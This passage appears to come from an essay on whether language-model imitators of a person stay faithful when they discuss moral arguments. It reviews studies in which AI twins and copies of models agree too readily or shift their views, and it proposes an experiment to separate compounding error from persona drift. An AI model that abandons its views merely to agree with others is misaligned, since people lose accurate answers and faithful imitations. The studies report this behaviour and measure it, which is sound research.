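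It is hard to say whether these are more changes than people would make, because no people took part and the models weren't imitating anyone. In the retest study of sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of people's ratings crossed the midpoint within about a week, but nobody had argued with the participants. Some of the models' changes may also have had nothing to do with the arguments, so an experiment on persuasion needs a control in which the model reconsiders its answers alone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions, and the researchers kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Only 63% of the answers to those questions stayed the same when the model reflected on them alone.

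Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts, which produced smaller shifts. Masking the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift, so the models seem to have responded more to the text's general slant than to specific arguments. People may do this too, but if Ruth changed her view of Z because of an argument, an imitator that changes its view because of a text's slant isn't reasoning as she did.

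*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing human comparison. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss 107 disputed statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after talking to each of the other three group members for four minutes. The researchers then built an AI twin of each participant from demographic details, the initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the participant's first public post.

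The twins agreed with each other too readily. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people but by 0.34 among twins built with Llama 3.1 8B. People also moved towards their partners' views, but less than the twins did. One participant distrusted mainstream news organisations throughout, while the twin wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

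Fine-tuning the model on other participants' conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the fall among people. It also helped on topics that weren't in the training data, and the twin of the news sceptic stayed sceptical. Excessive agreement is therefore at least partly a product of training, and developers can reduce it. But the discussions lasted only minutes, and the fine-tuned models still made errors about who changed their opinion and by how much.

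A model can also change in the same direction as people for a different reason. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds. This setup is closer to HCHᴾ than any of the other experiments. In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to help others, all six models became more accepting of the harm than they were alone. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8. Groups of people shift in this direction too, which an earlier study attributed entirely to people giving more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew.

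If copies of Ruth's imitator discussed Z, they might similarly become more willing to accept it because they cared less about the objections. A real group of people like Ruth might also accept it, but because they cared more about the extra happy lives.

### Telling apart three causes of drift

An imitator of Ruth might start by rejecting Z and end by accepting it for at least three reasons. It may have made a small mistake about her and then built on it, a problem known in learning theory as compounding error. It may have slipped back into its default assistant character. Or Ruth would have changed her mind too, in which case the imitator is still faithful.

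The experiments so far only partly separate these causes. In *DEBATE*, twins made larger errors when they read simulated conversations than when they read the real ones, which suggests that errors accumulate. But in the simulated conversations the discussion partners were simulated too, so the twins saw different arguments than the people they copied did. The real conversations also contained each person's own replies, which would help any model guess their final opinion.

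A better comparison would give people and imitators the same arguments. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who, like Ruth, accept the steps and transitivity but reject Z, and build an imitator of each from records made beforehand. Half the people would hear about A, A+ and B first, and the other half about Z first. Each imitator would get the same order as its person. After every argument, the person and the imitator would each write a reply and say which claims they still accepted. Another group of people would read unrelated text of the same length, to show how much people's answers change without any argument.

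The researchers would then rerun the imitators with one thing changed at a time:

| Change to the imitator's run | If errors accumulated | If the assistant character returned | If the person would also have revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the person's real replies in place of its own | Much of the drift disappears | Some drift probably remains | It still revises, as the person did |
| The description of the person is repeated before each question | Little changes | Much of the drift disappears | It still revises |
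| It reads unrelated text of the same length | It may drift in various directions | It drifts towards the plain assistant's answers | It doesn't revise |

The researchers would also need to put the same arguments to the model with no person assigned, to see how the assistant answers by default. If the assistant happened to agree with Ruth about Z, a model that had gone back to answering as the assistant would still seem to be imitating her faithfully.

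Suppose 60% of the people who hear the steps first accept Z, but 85% of their imitators do. The imitators' figure falls to 70% when they read the people's real replies instead of their own, and to 62% when the description is also repeated. The imitators' own replies would then account for 15 of the 25 excess percentage points, the description losing influence for 8, and something else for 2. The 15 is probably too high, because the real replies also reveal what the people were starting to think. The causes also overlap, since an imitator that has stopped answering in character writes replies that mislead it later.

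Even if the imitators matched the 60%, the researchers would still have to compare each one with the person it was trained to imitate and check which claim each gave up.
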